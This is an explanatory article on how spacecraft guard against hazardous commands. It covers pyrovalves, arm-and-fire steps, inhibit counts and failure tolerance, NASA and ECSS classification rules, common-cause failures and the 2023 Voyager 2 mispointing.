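# Hazardous command interlocks and arm-and-fire protections on spacecraft

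## What makes some spacecraft commands dangerous, and what can stop them?

Hazardous command interlocks and arm-and-fire protections are the devices, checks and procedures that keep a spacecraft from taking a destructive or irreversible action by mistake. Most commands that operators radio to a spacecraft do little harm if sent in error. An operator who switches off a heater, for example, can usually switch it on again. But a few commands fire explosive devices, burn propellant or separate one part of a vehicle from another, and no later command can undo these actions.

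NASA's *Hazardous Commands*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, defines a hazardous command as one whose execution could lead to a critical or catastrophic hazard. "Catastrophic" typically means deaths or the loss of the vehicle. The definition covers commands that run by accident, out of sequence or incorrectly. It also covers commands that weaken the control of such a hazard, for instance by removing one of the barriers against it, so a command can be hazardous even if it has no visible effect.

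### A valve that opens once

The command to fire a pyrotechnic valve, or pyrovalve, illustrates most of the problem. A normally closed pyrovalve blocks a pipe in the propulsion system until an explosive charge opens it. Pyrovalves are typically lighter and more reliable than other valves, use less electrical power, and are usually cheaper (NASA, 2015). They hold back propellant or the gas that pressurizes it, whose toxicity, reactivity, temperature or pressure may endanger people nearby.

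*Functional Performance of Pyrovalves* (Bement, 1996) describes tests of five valve designs at NASA's Langley Research Center. In most of them, closed metal fittings inside the valve block the pipe. An electric current sets off a small charge, and the hot gases drive a steel piston that shears the ends off the fittings so that fluid can flow. In a design that had qualified for the Apollo program, the piston travels 0.35 inch (about 9 mm) and wedges itself into its bore. It is designed to wedge because, if the fluid's pressure pushed it back, fluid would leak into the chamber where the charge had burned. After test firings of that design, pushing the piston out again took an average of 4,785 pounds of force.

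No command can close a pyrotechnic valve that has fired open, because the charge has burned, the metal has broken, and the fluid has already moved down the pipe. An engineer who wants to be able to shut the line later has to install a second valve that closes when fired, which also works only once.

### From the console to the charge

The command passes through several pieces of equipment between the operator's decision and the piston's movement. NASA warns that a longer command path makes a wrong response more likely, through channel noise, link outages, equipment malfunctions and human error. Each stage has its own typical fault and needs its own protection.

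The most likely fault at the console is that an operator sends the wrong command, or sends the right one at the wrong time. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a guide to finding ways software can cause or fail to prevent harm, describes a simple defence in which the console requires confirmation of hazardous commands. The console highlights the Cancel button by default and places the OK button away from the original send button, so an accidental double click or double press of the Enter key does not send the command.

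Such a prompt catches accidental inputs, but it is much less effective when an operator is confident and mistaken, or when the error is in a command file that a colleague prepared earlier. The developer documentation *Command Errors* acknowledges that no fixed set of checks can confirm that a command file matches what its author intended. The usual remedy is to run the file where mistakes do little harm, for example on a model of the spacecraft or on a copy of the flight software or hardware on the ground.

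Noise on the radio link can turn a one into a zero. *TC Synchronization and Channel Coding* (2021), from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common formats, explains one protection. The sending equipment splits the data into 56-bit blocks and adds seven check bits computed from each block. Any two valid blocks, including their check bits, differ in at least four places. A receiver that detects errors without correcting them will therefore catch any one, two or three wrong bits in a block, and the spacecraft discards the damaged command.

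The receiver can instead use the same code to correct a single wrong bit, which gets more commands through a noisy link. In that mode it can reliably detect only two errors. A block with three wrong bits may differ by only one bit from a different valid block, and the decoder will then change it into that block. Correcting errors therefore slightly raises the chance of acting on a corrupted command but lowers the chance of losing a good one. In either mode, the code protects only against errors introduced in transit. A mistaken command passes if the ground encodes it correctly, and so does a forged one unless the spacecraft also checks who sent it.

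On board, the radio receiver passes the bits to a command decoder. According to ESA's *Telemetry & Telecommand*, the data-handling system decodes each command and then either sends it to the appropriate subsystem or executes it itself. In the larger spacecraft that TU Delft's *Command & Data Handling* lecture notes describe, the decoder normally forwards commands to the onboard computer, which instructs the subsystems over data links. A fault here could deliver a correct command to the wrong unit. On one data link common in large spacecraft, every message therefore carries its recipient's address and a check bit that can reveal a single flipped bit, and the recipient replies with its own address and a status report.

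The onboard flight software brings a new kind of risk because it can issue the fire command without an operator. Engineers load it with stored sequences, which are lists of commands that run automatically. These sequences save time in an emergency and reduce the number of commands people must send by hand, but NASA points out that they can also remove every barrier against a hazard in a single action.

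The protection at this stage is an interlock, an arrangement that prevents an action until stated conditions hold. NASA's guide gives the example of a wind tunnel in which the command to start the turbine has no effect unless the access door is shut and locked. A spacecraft can test its own state in the same way, which engineers call a prerequisite check. For instance, software should not detonate the bolts that release a payload while the vehicle is in its pre-launch mode. If a condition fails, the software should reject the command and alert whoever sent it. To guard against errors in the software itself, NASA also requires that no single software event or action be able to start an identified hazard.

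The driver circuit comes last and connects the charge to a power source. Software checks offer little help against faults in this circuit. A transistor can fail in a way that lets current through, or a charged particle from space can flip the output of the final logic gate, bypassing every check before it.

An inhibit is a physical device, such as an open relay or a closed valve, that blocks the energy or material an action needs. NASA's *Including Key Design Features in Safety-Critical Pyrotechnic Firing Circuits* (2023) recommends a circuit with three inhibits in the current's path to the initiator, the small electrically heated charge that starts the explosion. Inhibits don't block stray current that arises in the wires between them and the initiator, so designers must also keep electrical noise in those wires well below the level that could set off the initiator.

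Designers let operators or software remove these inhibits in steps. Arming a system puts it one deliberate step short of acting. In a bulletin on the explosive systems that destroy a rocket when it strays off course, NASA (2023) describes arming as bringing power up to the last remaining inhibits and switching on the electronics that control them. Executing, or firing, means giving the separate final command that makes the armed system act. If a stray fire command reaches an unarmed circuit, there is no power for it to release.

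### Why a correction comes too late

A pyrovalve typically opens within milliseconds of receiving current. If an operator notices a mistake one second after sending the command and immediately sends a cancellation, the cancellation will reach the spacecraft one second after the command, whatever the distance, because both signals travel at the speed of light. The operator has time to cancel only if the spacecraft holds the command before executing it, either for a set time or until a second command arrives.

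The farther away a spacecraft is, the longer it takes operators to learn that something has gone wrong. Greenwood (2026), in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*, notes that light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and a full day to reach Voyager 1, which in November 2026 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, nearly 26 billion kilometres. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, as saying that diagnosing anything takes two days, "and so we can't do anything fast." If a valve on a spacecraft that far away opened by accident, the first sign would reach Earth a day later, and any response would arrive a day after that. Safeguards against a bad command therefore have to be in place before the command arrives, and NASA asks for robust ones on board wherever communication delays limit help from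 the ground.

### Acting when not wanted, and failing to act when needed

Every protection described so far works by stopping a command, and each can stop a good one. If the valve never opens, the engine gets no propellant and the mission may fail. Robertson's *Safety Critical Mechanisms* lists the two most obvious ways for a mechanism to fail as not working when needed and working at some other time. Robertson adds a third that designers overlook more easily, which is jamming halfway. In a hypothetical case, a latch seizes while gripping both a satellite and the Space Shuttle, and the shuttle can neither release the satellite nor close its doors to return to Earth.

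NASA calls a function "must-work" if it does harm by failing to act, and "must-not-work" if it does harm by acting when it isn't wanted. The same function is often both. A spacecraft has no power if its solar panels never unfold, but they may wreck it if they unfold inside the rocket's nose cone. A pyrovalve on a tank of toxic propellant must stay shut while technicians work around the spacecraft, then open when the engine needs fuel.

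Engineers measure protection against both dangers by failure tolerance, the number of failures or operator errors that a design can take before the harm occurs. The NASA (2018) glossary defines it as the ability to sustain a certain number of failures and still retain capability, which fits must-work functions best. For a must-not-work function, the barrier has to survive the failures. A single circuit therefore has two failure tolerances, which can differ.

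An example with two switches shows why. Suppose each switch has a probability *p* of letting current through when nobody has commanded it to close, and a probability *q* of staying open when somebody has. (Switches can fail in other ways. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* includes reopening after closing normally.) Suppose also that the switches fail independently.

Two switches in series, one after the other on the same wire, pass current only when both close. An unwanted firing then requires both switches to fail, which has probability *p*². But either switch can block a wanted firing by staying open, and the probability of that rises to 2*q* − *q*². With two switches in parallel, on separate wires to the same charge, either switch can fire it alone. The probability of an unwanted firing is then 2*p* − *p*², and the probability that a wanted firing fails is *q*². The table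 uses one in a thousand for both *p* and *q*, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Arrangement | Acts when not wanted | Fails to act when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two in series | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Two in parallel | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two parallel branches, each with two in series | about 2 in 1,000,000 | about 4 in 1,000,000 |

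Two switches in series tolerate one stuck closed but none stuck open, while two in parallel tolerate the reverse. The same tradeoff applies to software. A rule that requires all of several conditions (an AND) behaves like switches in series, and a rule that requires any one of them (an OR) behaves like switches in parallel. NASA tells analysts to be suspicious of ORs in the logic that triggers automatic responses, since each adds a condition that could set off the response. It also warns that making a change of vehicle state depend on many ANDs puts must-work functions at risk.

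A second complete destruct system makes a rocket more likely to destroy itself when it should, but it also adds another system that can go off by accident. NASA therefore holds that protection against unwanted firing must be built into each unit, because redundancy between units cannot provide it.

The last row of the table combines both kinds of protection. With four switches, both dangers are far less likely than with a single switch, but the design needs more parts, weight and testing. NASA recommends a similar combination for a launch-pad system that floods fires with water. Parallel control devices open the valves, so the water still flows if one device fails, and separate "arm" and "activate" switches prevent one faulty switch from starting the flow.

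These figures hold only if the switches fail independently. If a stored sequence closes both switches of a series pair on a single trigger, one false trigger fires the charge, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The number of inhibits a design needs depends on how severe the harm would be, but two inhibits that share a command, a power supply or a circuit board may give little more protection than one.

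## How are commands sorted by the harm they could do?

Every protection costs money and can block an action that the mission needs, so engineers reserve the strongest ones for the commands that could do the most harm. To find those commands, they start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could cause harm, the possible causes of each, and the measures that control it. Under NASA's definition, a command is hazardous only if it could cause a critical or catastrophic hazard listed in the analysis, or weaken the control of any hazard listed there. The definition covers messages between two pieces of onboard software as well as commands from an operator.

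The clause about weakened controls covers commands that remove an inhibit or reduce failure tolerance. Suppose three open relays separate a battery from an initiator. Closing the first relay has no visible effect, because the other two still block the current. The command is hazardous because it leaves only two of the three barriers on which the hazard analysis was based. Switching off a pressure sensor may also be hazardous, if the software needs its readings to shut a valve before a tank bursts. Without this clause, a designer could guard the final fire command heavily but allow a single command, sent carelessly, to remove all the other inhibits.

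### Severity, and who gets hurt

Analysts assign each hazard a severity class based on its worst credible outcome. The wording varies between agencies, but typically a catastrophic hazard could kill people or destroy the vehicle, a critical one could cause severe injury or major damage, and a marginal one could cause minor injury or minor damage. Probability does not affect the class, so a hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic however unlikely it is. The class helps determine how many independent inhibits a design needs. Under NASA's definition, a command is not hazardous merely because it could directly cause marginal harm.

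The top class covers both harm to people and loss of the vehicle, which often need separate treatment. On a crewed vehicle, losing the vehicle usually means losing the crew. But an uncrewed probe can fail completely in deep space without hurting anyone, and a working probe on the launch pad can poison the technicians around it.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which space agencies and industry agree on common rules, has separate standards for safety and for dependability, which is about whether the system will do its job. Restagno (2016), in *ECSS-Q-ST-40C*, an ESA training course on the safety standard, lists human life and the environment among the things space systems must not endanger. When ECSS (2009) revised the safety standard, it adopted a common severity scheme for both standards, so a project can rate threats to people and threats to the mission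 on the same scale.

One reason to keep them apart is that different people have the authority to accept each risk. A project can choose to risk its own satellite, but it cannot accept a risk on behalf of the people who live near the launch site. In the United States, Space Systems Command's *SSCMAN91-710V7* (2022), part of the safety manual for the launch ranges at Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg, leaves it to the range's military commander to approve any tailored version that affects public safety. European missions, by contrast, tailor the ECSS standard on spacecraft operations to their own needs.

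The word "safety" doesn't always show which kind of harm an author means. The international standard ISO 14950 defines safety as the extent of onboard protection against failure, together with fail-safe modes, and its definition doesn't mention people. India adopted the standard unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Space Systems — Unmanned Spacecraft Operability* (2024).

### Mission-critical and locally-critical functions

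ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) sorts the functions of uncrewed spacecraft in flight by their effect on the mission. A locally-critical function can temporarily or permanently degrade its own part of the spacecraft if it runs in the wrong context, such as at the wrong time, but it doesn't compromise anything at a higher level. A mission-critical function can permanently degrade the mission if it runs in the wrong context or runs incorrectly. Degradation of the mission is permanent if neither the main equipment nor any backup can restore what was lost during the rest of the mission.

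Jamming the filter wheel on one of six cameras would probably affect only that camera, but the mission could lose most of its data if a command jammed its only large antenna halfway through deployment.

A critical telecommand activates a mission-critical function. The term is largely unrelated to "critical hazard", which means a hazard in the second-highest severity class. A critical telecommand might end a mission without endangering anyone.

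A command's category determines which protections it needs. ECSS requires at least two separate command actions to carry out a mission-critical function, such as an arm command followed by an execute command. It also requires redundant commands that reach the function by onboard routes with no shared nodes or paths, so that the function works when needed.

ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), the previous edition, used some different terms. It had a clause headed "Critical telecommands" but did not define the phrase. It defined a "vital function" as one that is essential to mission success and can cause permanent degradation if it runs wrongly, in the wrong context, or fails to run when it should. A "vital telecommand" activated such a function through hardware, without onboard software.

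The 2025 edition drops "vital" and introduces "essential telecommands", which it defines only by their route, as commands the spacecraft distributes without involving its software. This is tidier because it separates how much harm a command could do from how it travels. But only the definition of a vital function covered a function's failure to run. The definition of a mission-critical function, which is the same in both editions, does not mention such failures. A designer who follows the 2025 definitions literally could overlook a function that is dangerous only if it fails to run, such as a heater that has to come on before a battery freezes.

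ECSS also narrowed its clause on critical commands. The rule of two command actions covered "mission-critical and safety-critical functions" in 2008, but only mission-critical ones in 2025. In the change log, ECSS attributes the new terminology to modern usage and doesn't discuss this deletion. Engineers now have to look in the safety standard to find out how to protect technicians from a command.

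### Eight commands

The table below applies both approaches to an imaginary uncrewed spacecraft with toxic propellant. The second column classifies commands by NASA's definition when technicians are working nearby, and the third by the 2025 European definitions when the spacecraft is in flight. A real project would base its classes on its own hazard analysis and could classify the commands differently.

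| Command | Before launch, people nearby | In flight, no crew | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on an instrument heater | Not hazardous | Locally-critical at most | Overheating could damage the instrument, but the rest of the spacecraft keeps working |
| Switch off the transmitter | Not hazardous | Not mission-critical while the receiver works | Operators lose data until they switch it on again |
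| Load memory | Depends on the contents | Depends on the contents | The same command can update a star catalogue or overwrite the software that controls a valve |
| Disable a fault protection response | Hazardous if the response controls a listed hazard | Mission-critical if a later fault could do permanent damage | Nothing happens at once, but a single fault may now be enough |
| Open a propellant isolation valve | Hazardous | Mission-critical if a valve downstream leaks | It removes a barrier, though operators can usually close the valve again |
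| Arm the pyrotechnics | Hazardous | Unclear | It removes inhibits but fires nothing |
| Fire the pyrotechnics | Hazardous | Mission-critical | The charge works once |
| Start a main engine burn | Hazardous | Mission-critical | Exhaust can kill people nearby, and in flight nobody can recover the propellant or be sure of correcting the orbit |

Arming is unclear in the third column because a critical telecommand has to *activate* a mission-critical function, and an arm command activates nothing by itself. Most engineers would presumably still treat it as critical, since ECSS counts arming as one of the two actions that carry out the function. NASA's definition clearly covers arming because it expressly includes commands that remove an inhibit.

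ECSS gives switching the transmitter on and off as an example of a "critical function" that an essential telecommand may control. An untimely shutdown normally loses only some data, but operators must be able to send the command when the onboard computer has failed. "Critical" here describes how badly they may need the command, not how much harm it could do.

A general command to load memory cannot be assigned a single class, because its effect depends entirely on the data it carries. ECSS reduces this problem by requiring a dedicated command for each change to onboard parameters and configuration tables, instead of a general memory load. For example, a command that can change only a camera's exposure time is easy to classify. For mission-critical loads into a register, a small store that directly controls equipment, ECSS requires a separate execute command so that operators can check the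 data before it takes effect.

Operators sometimes need to disable fault protection, for example when a broken sensor keeps triggering the wrong response. ECSS therefore requires that they be able to disable almost any fault-protection response. It also requires protection against changing a response by accident, and suggests a two-step process in which operators first switch off a lock and then make the change.

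### From a category to a label on the console

Mission control software can attach these categories to individual commands. *Enum Significance.Levels*, from the documentation for one such system, Yamcs, lists three levels from the ISO standard. A *critical* command could cause irreversible loss or damage to the mission if it ran at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration. A *vital* command is essential to success and could cause a momentary loss of the mission if someone sent it at the wrong time. A *forbidden* command could do irreversible damage, and nobody expects to use it, even in a foreseeable emergency. Designers include such commands in case something unforeseen happens.

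The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, maintains XTCE, a format that many control systems use to exchange lists of commands. In 2008 Kevin Rice of NASA pointed out that an XTCE file could mark a command as significant without any information about why. According to OMG's *DefaultSignicance element can have no content at all* (2009), version 1.2 fixed this by requiring a level of consequence. Engineers can also record which system is at risk and the reason for the warning.

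The names of the levels still differ between systems, so an engineer moving from one to another could easily misread how serious a command is. OMG's *XML Telemetric & Command Exchange Format*, a list of unresolved problems, includes a report that the standard's text names the levels none, watch, warning, distress, critical and severe, while its machine-readable definition uses normal, vital, critical, forbidden and two user-defined levels. Yamcs uses the names from the text, so a vital command appears there as "distress" and a forbidden one as "severe".

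Omissions are probably more dangerous than odd names. In Yamcs, a command with no other level falls into "none", so a dangerous command that an analyst overlooks gets the same treatment as a harmless one.

### Commands that defeat a single label

Commands whose effect depends on circumstances are hard to classify, even in a complete and careful list. In the factory, with empty tanks, a command that opens a thruster valve only produces a click. On the launch pad, with full tanks, the same command could release toxic propellant next to a technician. In orbit, it may be part of a routine adjustment that the spacecraft makes several times a day.

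Redundant equipment creates a similar problem. A spacecraft with two working receivers can still receive commands if operators switch off the second. If the first has already failed, the same command leaves the spacecraft unable to receive any more commands, including one to turn the receiver back on. ECSS does not allow any telecommand to lead to permanent loss of the ability to command the spacecraft, regardless of how the command is labelled or how routine it looks.

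Stored sequences are harder to classify, because commands that are safe alone may be dangerous together. Suppose a spacecraft has a 600 watt-hour battery and its basic equipment uses 200 watts. It can turn its solar panels away from the Sun for two hours, which takes 400 watt-hours from the battery. It can also run a 150-watt instrument for two hours while the panels are in sunlight. Neither command removes an inhibit, but a sequence that does both at once needs 700 watt-hours, so the battery runs out about 17 minutes before the two hours are up.

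This problem remains under the European ECSS rules. They allow only one function per telecommand, but a telecommand that loads or starts a schedule counts as one function however many commands the schedule contains. Engineers therefore can't tell from the label on "start schedule" what will happen next. They have to classify each schedule as a whole, by working out or simulating what its commands do together.

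### How a routine command silenced Voyager 2

In July 2023, a routine adjustment meant to point Voyager 2's antenna more accurately at Earth cut off contact with the spacecraft. Flight controllers had noticed that the command's parameters were wrong and prepared a corrected version, but "we accidentally sent the earlier version of the command", the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, says in Cosmos' *How did NASA lose and recover Voyager 2?* (2023).

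According to NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), the commands sent on 21 July left the antenna pointing 2 degrees away from Earth. This put Earth outside the antenna's narrow beam. Hackaday's *Voyager Command Glitch Causes Unplanned Pause in Communications* (2023) gives the beam's width as 2.3 degrees in the S radio band and 0.5 degrees in the X band. If those widths are measured between half-power points, as is usual, the edges of the beam are only 1.15 and 0.25 degrees from its centre.

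Voyager 2 receives commands in the wider band. Signals arriving 2 degrees off centre would have about an eighth of their normal strength, according to a standard approximation for the shape of a beam, so the spacecraft might still receive them. On 1 August NASA announced that its antennas had detected the spacecraft's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield any data. The station in Canberra then transmitted a command to turn the antenna back, with a signal about 250% stronger than normal, according to Cosmos. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked. Data began to return on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

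If this attempt had failed, the spacecraft would probably have recovered by itself. Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna on Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October. That automatic reset makes the pointing command difficult to classify. With the reset working, the mistake risked about twelve weeks of silence, which would now count as temporary mission degradation under ECSS. If the reset had been off or broken and the strong signal had not got through, the same mistake could have ended the mission. The pointing command's class therefore depended on whether the reset was working, and disabling the reset would have made every later pointing command more dangerous.

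A command's classification also depends on the definition used. The 2008 European standard counted a state in which the ground could no longer control the spacecraft, for example because contact was lost, as "loss of mission". Read literally, that covers Voyager 2's two weeks of silence. The 2025 edition counts only a spacecraft that can no longer achieve its goals. On the ISO scale that Yamcs uses, the command that caused the silence best fits the "vital" level, because it caused a momentary loss.

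Labelling the command as vital might not have prevented the error, because the controllers asked to confirm it would have believed they were sending the corrected version. Labels are assigned by type of command, and the fault was in the parameters. NASA's guidance calls for software to check that parameters are correct and within range before a hazardous command runs, but a turn of 2 degrees would be within range for many ordinary manoeuvres. A useful check would have had to calculate where the antenna would end up pointing and compare that with the direction of Earth.

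### Making the rule depend on the state

If labels must be fixed, a designer can label each command for its worst possible context. This is the safe choice, and often the only one for hardware, since nobody can add a relay after launch. But labeling every command this way would make half of them critical, and operators who confirm dozens of critical commands every day soon do so without thinking.

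Alternatively, the treatment of a command can vary with the situation. XTCE allows a project to give a command different levels of significance in different operating contexts, so the thruster command could carry a warning on the launch pad and none in orbit. ECSS goes further and requires the spacecraft itself to block forbidden mode transitions, which are changes of operating mode that it was not designed for or whose preconditions it doesn't meet. A similar rule could, for instance, block the power-intensive sequence unless the battery would still hold a safe charge at the end.

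These rules depend on knowing the spacecraft's state correctly. ECSS requires that operators can tell unambiguously from routine telemetry whether the conditions for a configuration-dependent command hold. It also calls for at least two independent measurements of the state of every mission-critical function. If one faulty sensor could make an open valve appear closed, the rule might permit a command it was meant to block, or reject one the spacecraft needs to survive.

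ECSS requires a way for the ground to force a forbidden mode transition in exceptional circumstances. Its example is the end of a mission, when operators deliberately drain a spacecraft's energy and make it unusable. Once they force the transition, the requirements on the safety of the spacecraft and its equipment no longer apply. Because the override can remove other protections, it is hazardous under NASA's definition whenever one of those protections controls a listed hazard.

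## How many independent inhibits are enough?

On spacecraft that carry people or fly near them, the severity class of a hazard usually sets the minimum number of inhibits. A function that could cause a catastrophic hazard by acting at the wrong time needs three independent inhibits, and one that could cause a critical hazard needs two. Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022), another volume of the launch ranges' safety manual, also requires one inhibit for a marginal hazard.

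These numbers follow from failure tolerance. If each failure or operator error can remove only one inhibit, a design that must tolerate *f* failures needs *f* + 1 inhibits, so that at least one remains to prevent the hazard. Critical hazards require tolerance of one failure, and so two inhibits, while catastrophic hazards require tolerance of two failures, and so three inhibits. Under NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019), which covers equipment on the International Space Station, the two failures can be two hardware failures, two operator errors or one of each.

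The rule ignores how likely each failure is. An engineer can therefore check compliance on a circuit diagram before reliable failure rates exist for new hardware, but a poor relay counts as much as a good one. The derivation also depends heavily on the assumption that each failure removes only one inhibit, so a design in which one failure can remove all three has no failure tolerance.

### From the Shuttle to the 2026 propulsion standard

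The Space Shuttle carried other organisations' satellites, with their rocket motors and propellant, in a cargo bay directly behind the crew cabin. NASA's *Safety Policy and Requirements for Payloads Using the Space Transportation System* (1980) left mission success to each satellite's owner and set rules only for safety. It required two inhibits for critical functions and three for catastrophic ones, and it covered stray radio signals as well as failures and operator errors.

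One of the three inhibits had to block operation by radio command, so that it would stay in place however many wrong commands ground controllers sent. *Commercial Human-Rated System Certification* (2018), a standard from the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety (IAASS), lets designers encrypt the radio link instead. This is weaker protection against mistakes, because encryption doesn't stop an authorised operator's wrong command.

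NASA also required that the crew or the ground be able to verify at least two of the three inhibits. It waived this requirement if the inhibits' power and control circuits stayed unpowered until the satellite was a safe distance from the Shuttle. IAASS describes this break in the power supply as a fourth inhibit, between the power source and the other three. NASA therefore accepted an additional inhibit in place of verification.

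The space station requirements use the same numbers and add a rule about where the inhibits go. If preventing a catastrophic hazard means interrupting a direct current, NASA requires two inhibits in the supply wire and one in the return wire. Electronics boxes can contain loose wires, washers and other debris. If all three inhibits were in the supply wire, a loose live wire that touched the circuit beyond the last inhibit could bypass them all. An open switch in the return wire would normally still stop the current, because the current would have no path back to its source.

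The newest rules set a lower minimum. NASA's *Standard for the Control of Catastrophic Hazards in Human-Rated Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* (2026) requires tolerance of at least one failure for each catastrophic hazard, which means two inhibits for a must-not-work function. NASA warns that this may not always be adequate, and expects each programme to decide how much failure tolerance it needs by analysing how severe and how likely the hazard is.

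NASA requires programmes to identify every case in which a second propulsion failure would be catastrophic. For each one, a programme can either require tolerance of two failures or plan to abandon the mission after the first failure and get the crew home or to a safe haven as soon as possible. The second option needs less hardware and limits the time in which another failure could kill the crew, but it works only if somebody notices the first failure and the crew can reach safety before the next one.

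Some parts cannot sensibly have a backup. A propellant tank with three independent walls, for example, would be far too heavy. For these parts, NASA allows an exception called design for minimum risk, in which engineers rely on extra strength, strict manufacturing controls, inspection and testing. The exception covers only structural failures under pressure, such as a burst tank or a cracked combustion chamber. It excludes bellows and flexible hoses, which have a history of failing in service, as well as valves that stick and seals that leak. The ascent engine of the Apollo lunar module combined both approaches, with a single combustion chamber but redundant valves in series and parallel.

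The same NASA standard returns to three inhibits for stored propellant. From the time the tanks are loaded until the propulsion system is activated, at least three mechanical inhibits must prevent release through the normal flow path, and engineers must be able to verify each one independently. NASA explains the number mainly by precedent, citing range safety rules for prelaunch work and flight.

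### What counts as an inhibit

One of Space Systems Command's two tests for inhibits in explosive circuits is whether an inhibit is *valid*, meaning that it sits in the path of the current that would fire the device. Suppose a designer puts two relays in a control circuit, and both must close to operate a third relay in the wire to the initiator. Only the third relay is a valid inhibit, because if it sticks closed, current can reach the initiator even if the other two are open.

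An *independent* inhibit needs a separate action to remove it. Two open relays in the firing wire are both inhibits, but they are not independent if one command closes both or one failure can defeat both.

By these tests, a sensor is not an inhibit, because it can detect that a tank is over-pressurised but cannot block the flow of propellant. A software flag has a similar weakness. A program might withhold a fire command until a flag shows that the satellite has separated from its rocket, but if the switch that carries the current fails closed, withholding the command will not stop the current. For systems without specific rules of their own, Space Systems Command accepts only electrical or mechanical hardware as inhibits. It classes an operator's action as a way of controlling an inhibit, so a procedure that tells operators to leave a switch alone does not count as an additional inhibit.

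Other rules are less strict, or less clear. IAASS states that a device that only operates an inhibit does not count as one, but also that independent inhibits may be mechanical, electrical or software. The station's general rule requires three verifiable *controls*, a broader term that can include procedures, flight rules and crew training. NASA ranks these procedural measures last among its ways of reducing a hazard, partly because it is hard to verify that a crew understands a control's purpose. Where no more specific rule applied, a design with two switches and a procedure might therefore satisfy the station's rule but fail the range's.

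Independence also depends on where the parts are. NASA regards two controls as independent only if no single credible failure, event or environment can eliminate both. Redundant safety-critical circuits on the space station must run in separate cable bundles by different routes. The placement of pins in a connector also matters, since a bent pin can carry current around an inhibit.

Circuits that are separate in a drawing may not be separate in the finished vehicle. NASA recounts that assembly technicians chose the exact wire routing for some past designs and bundled redundant harnesses together because it was simpler. A fire or a sharp edge could then have damaged all the wires at once.

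### What shared causes do to the odds

The protection provided by multiple inhibits depends heavily on their independence. Suppose each of three inhibits has a probability of 0.001 of failing in a way that lets energy through. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail this way is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion.

Suppose that 5% of each inhibit's failures come from causes that defeat all three together, such as an overheated circuit board. The probability of a common-cause failure is then 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The remaining failures are independent, and the chance that they defeat all three inhibits is 0.00095 cubed, which is less than one in a billion. The total is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 50,000 times what it would be if all the failures were independent.

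The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of inhibits. It gives the chances in a million that all of them fail.

| Number of inhibits | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 10 | 50 |

If 5% of failures are shared, a third inhibit barely improves on two, and a fourth makes no visible difference. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% makes the design five times safer, which no number of extra inhibits of the same kind could do. Designers can reduce it by giving each inhibit its own command, wiring and power supply, or by using different kinds of device.

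The percentages are invented, and the model is crude. Some shared causes would defeat only two of the three inhibits, and the third would then reduce the risk much more than it does in the table. A third inhibit also helps if one of the others has already failed without anyone noticing.

### Knowing that the inhibits are still there

Hidden failures are a particular problem for inhibits in series. If one of three relays sticks closed, the circuit still stays off when the other two are open and still works when all three close, so an ordinary test of the whole circuit doesn't reveal the fault. The design has lost a third of its protection, and a second relay could stick the same way unnoticed. NASA therefore requires a test in which each inhibit cuts the power by itself for direct-current circuits that could cause a catastrophe.

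A test before launch cannot detect a relay that sticks afterwards, so designers add monitoring circuits. According to NASA, a device traditionally qualifies as a safety-critical inhibit only if its state is monitored. Without monitoring, nobody can fully verify how many failures the system would still tolerate.

The Shuttle rule of monitoring two of the three inhibits makes sense in these terms. If the crew can see that two are in place, the design can tolerate at least one more failure, even if the third has failed. NASA applied the same minimum to satellites that the Shuttle was to retrieve. While a satellite was still a safe distance away, its hazardous systems had to be confirmed as able to tolerate at least one failure.

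A monitor is useful only if it reports the true state of the equipment. A console that shows "valve closed" because someone sent a close command will show the same message if the valve jams open. At the launch pad, Space Systems Command requires the safety console to display the actual status of critical equipment, not just the commands sent to it. IAASS adds that the indicator should change if a monitor fails or loses its input, so that it does not keep showing a safe state.

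Monitoring circuits also introduce a risk, because they are wired to the hazardous system. IAASS therefore calls for limits on their current, or some other design that prevents a faulty monitor from triggering the function it monitors.

### Three valves and a safe distance

On a satellite with a small liquid-fuelled thruster, for example, NASA required at least three mechanically independent flow control devices, usually valves, in series between the tank and the engine. One had to isolate the tank from the rest of the pipework, and at least one had to return to its closed position if it lost the signal to open. If the isolation valve leaks and a false signal opens one of the other valves, the third valve keeps propellant out of the engine.

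For engines that burn a fuel with a separate oxidiser, IAASS requires six devices, three in series on the fuel side and three on the oxidiser side. The valves also keep the two liquids apart, which matters because some pairs ignite on contact.

Three valves would offer little protection if one stuck relay could supply power to all of them. The rules therefore also require at least three independent electrical inhibits to control when the valves open while the satellite is too close to another vehicle. IAASS specifies that the failure of one electrical inhibit must not open more than one valve. It notes that calling these devices inhibits is an exception to its own terminology, since they operate the valves and would elsewhere count only as controls.

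Satellites sometimes need to open the isolation valve before they reach a safe distance. NASA allowed this only on the flight crew's command, during final preparations for release. Three electrical inhibits still had to prevent any engine from firing. Before the valve opened, the crew or the ground had to confirm that at least two of the remaining inhibits were safe.

Opening the isolation valve can be dangerous even if the engine never fires. Hydrazine, a common propellant, can detonate when it rushes into an empty pipe and compresses and heats the gas ahead of it. If the satellite is attached to another vehicle, IAASS treats an accidental opening as a catastrophic hazard unless the pipe is already full or the system is known to be insensitive to this effect. When the hazard is catastrophic, the isolation valve needs three inhibits of its own.

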